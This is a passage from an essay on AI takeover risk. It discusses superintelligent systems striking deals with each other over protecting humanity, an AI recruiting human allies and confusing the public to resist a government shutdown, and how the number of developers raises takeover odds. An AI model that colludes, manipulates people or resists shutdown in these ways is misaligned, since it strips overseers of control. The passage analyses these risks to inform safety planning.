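Yudkowsky argues that if people could not align any superintelligent systems, those systems would gain more from a deal with one another than from protecting humanity. He adds that a plan for AIs to restrain one another does not provide a second attempt, because if it failed, nobody would be left to try again. That is true, but a plan that kept every failure small would not need a second attempt. Carlsmith's cases identify what such a plan would have to prevent.

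Containment could also fail because people disagree about what is happening. Christiano warned in his Toronto lectures that an AI could recruit human allies and play its opponents off against each other (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. He also told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak, so if one company paused for safety reasons, someone else might steal its system or the methods for building it.

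Spreading power more widely therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. Suppose ten companies each build a system that has an independent 5% chance of trying to take over. The chance that at least one system tries is about 40%. If the other companies and governments can contain it, they can learn from the incident, as chemical plant owners learn from an accident at one plant among a thousand. If they cannot contain it, having ten developers instead of one raises the risk of losing everything from 5% to about 40%.
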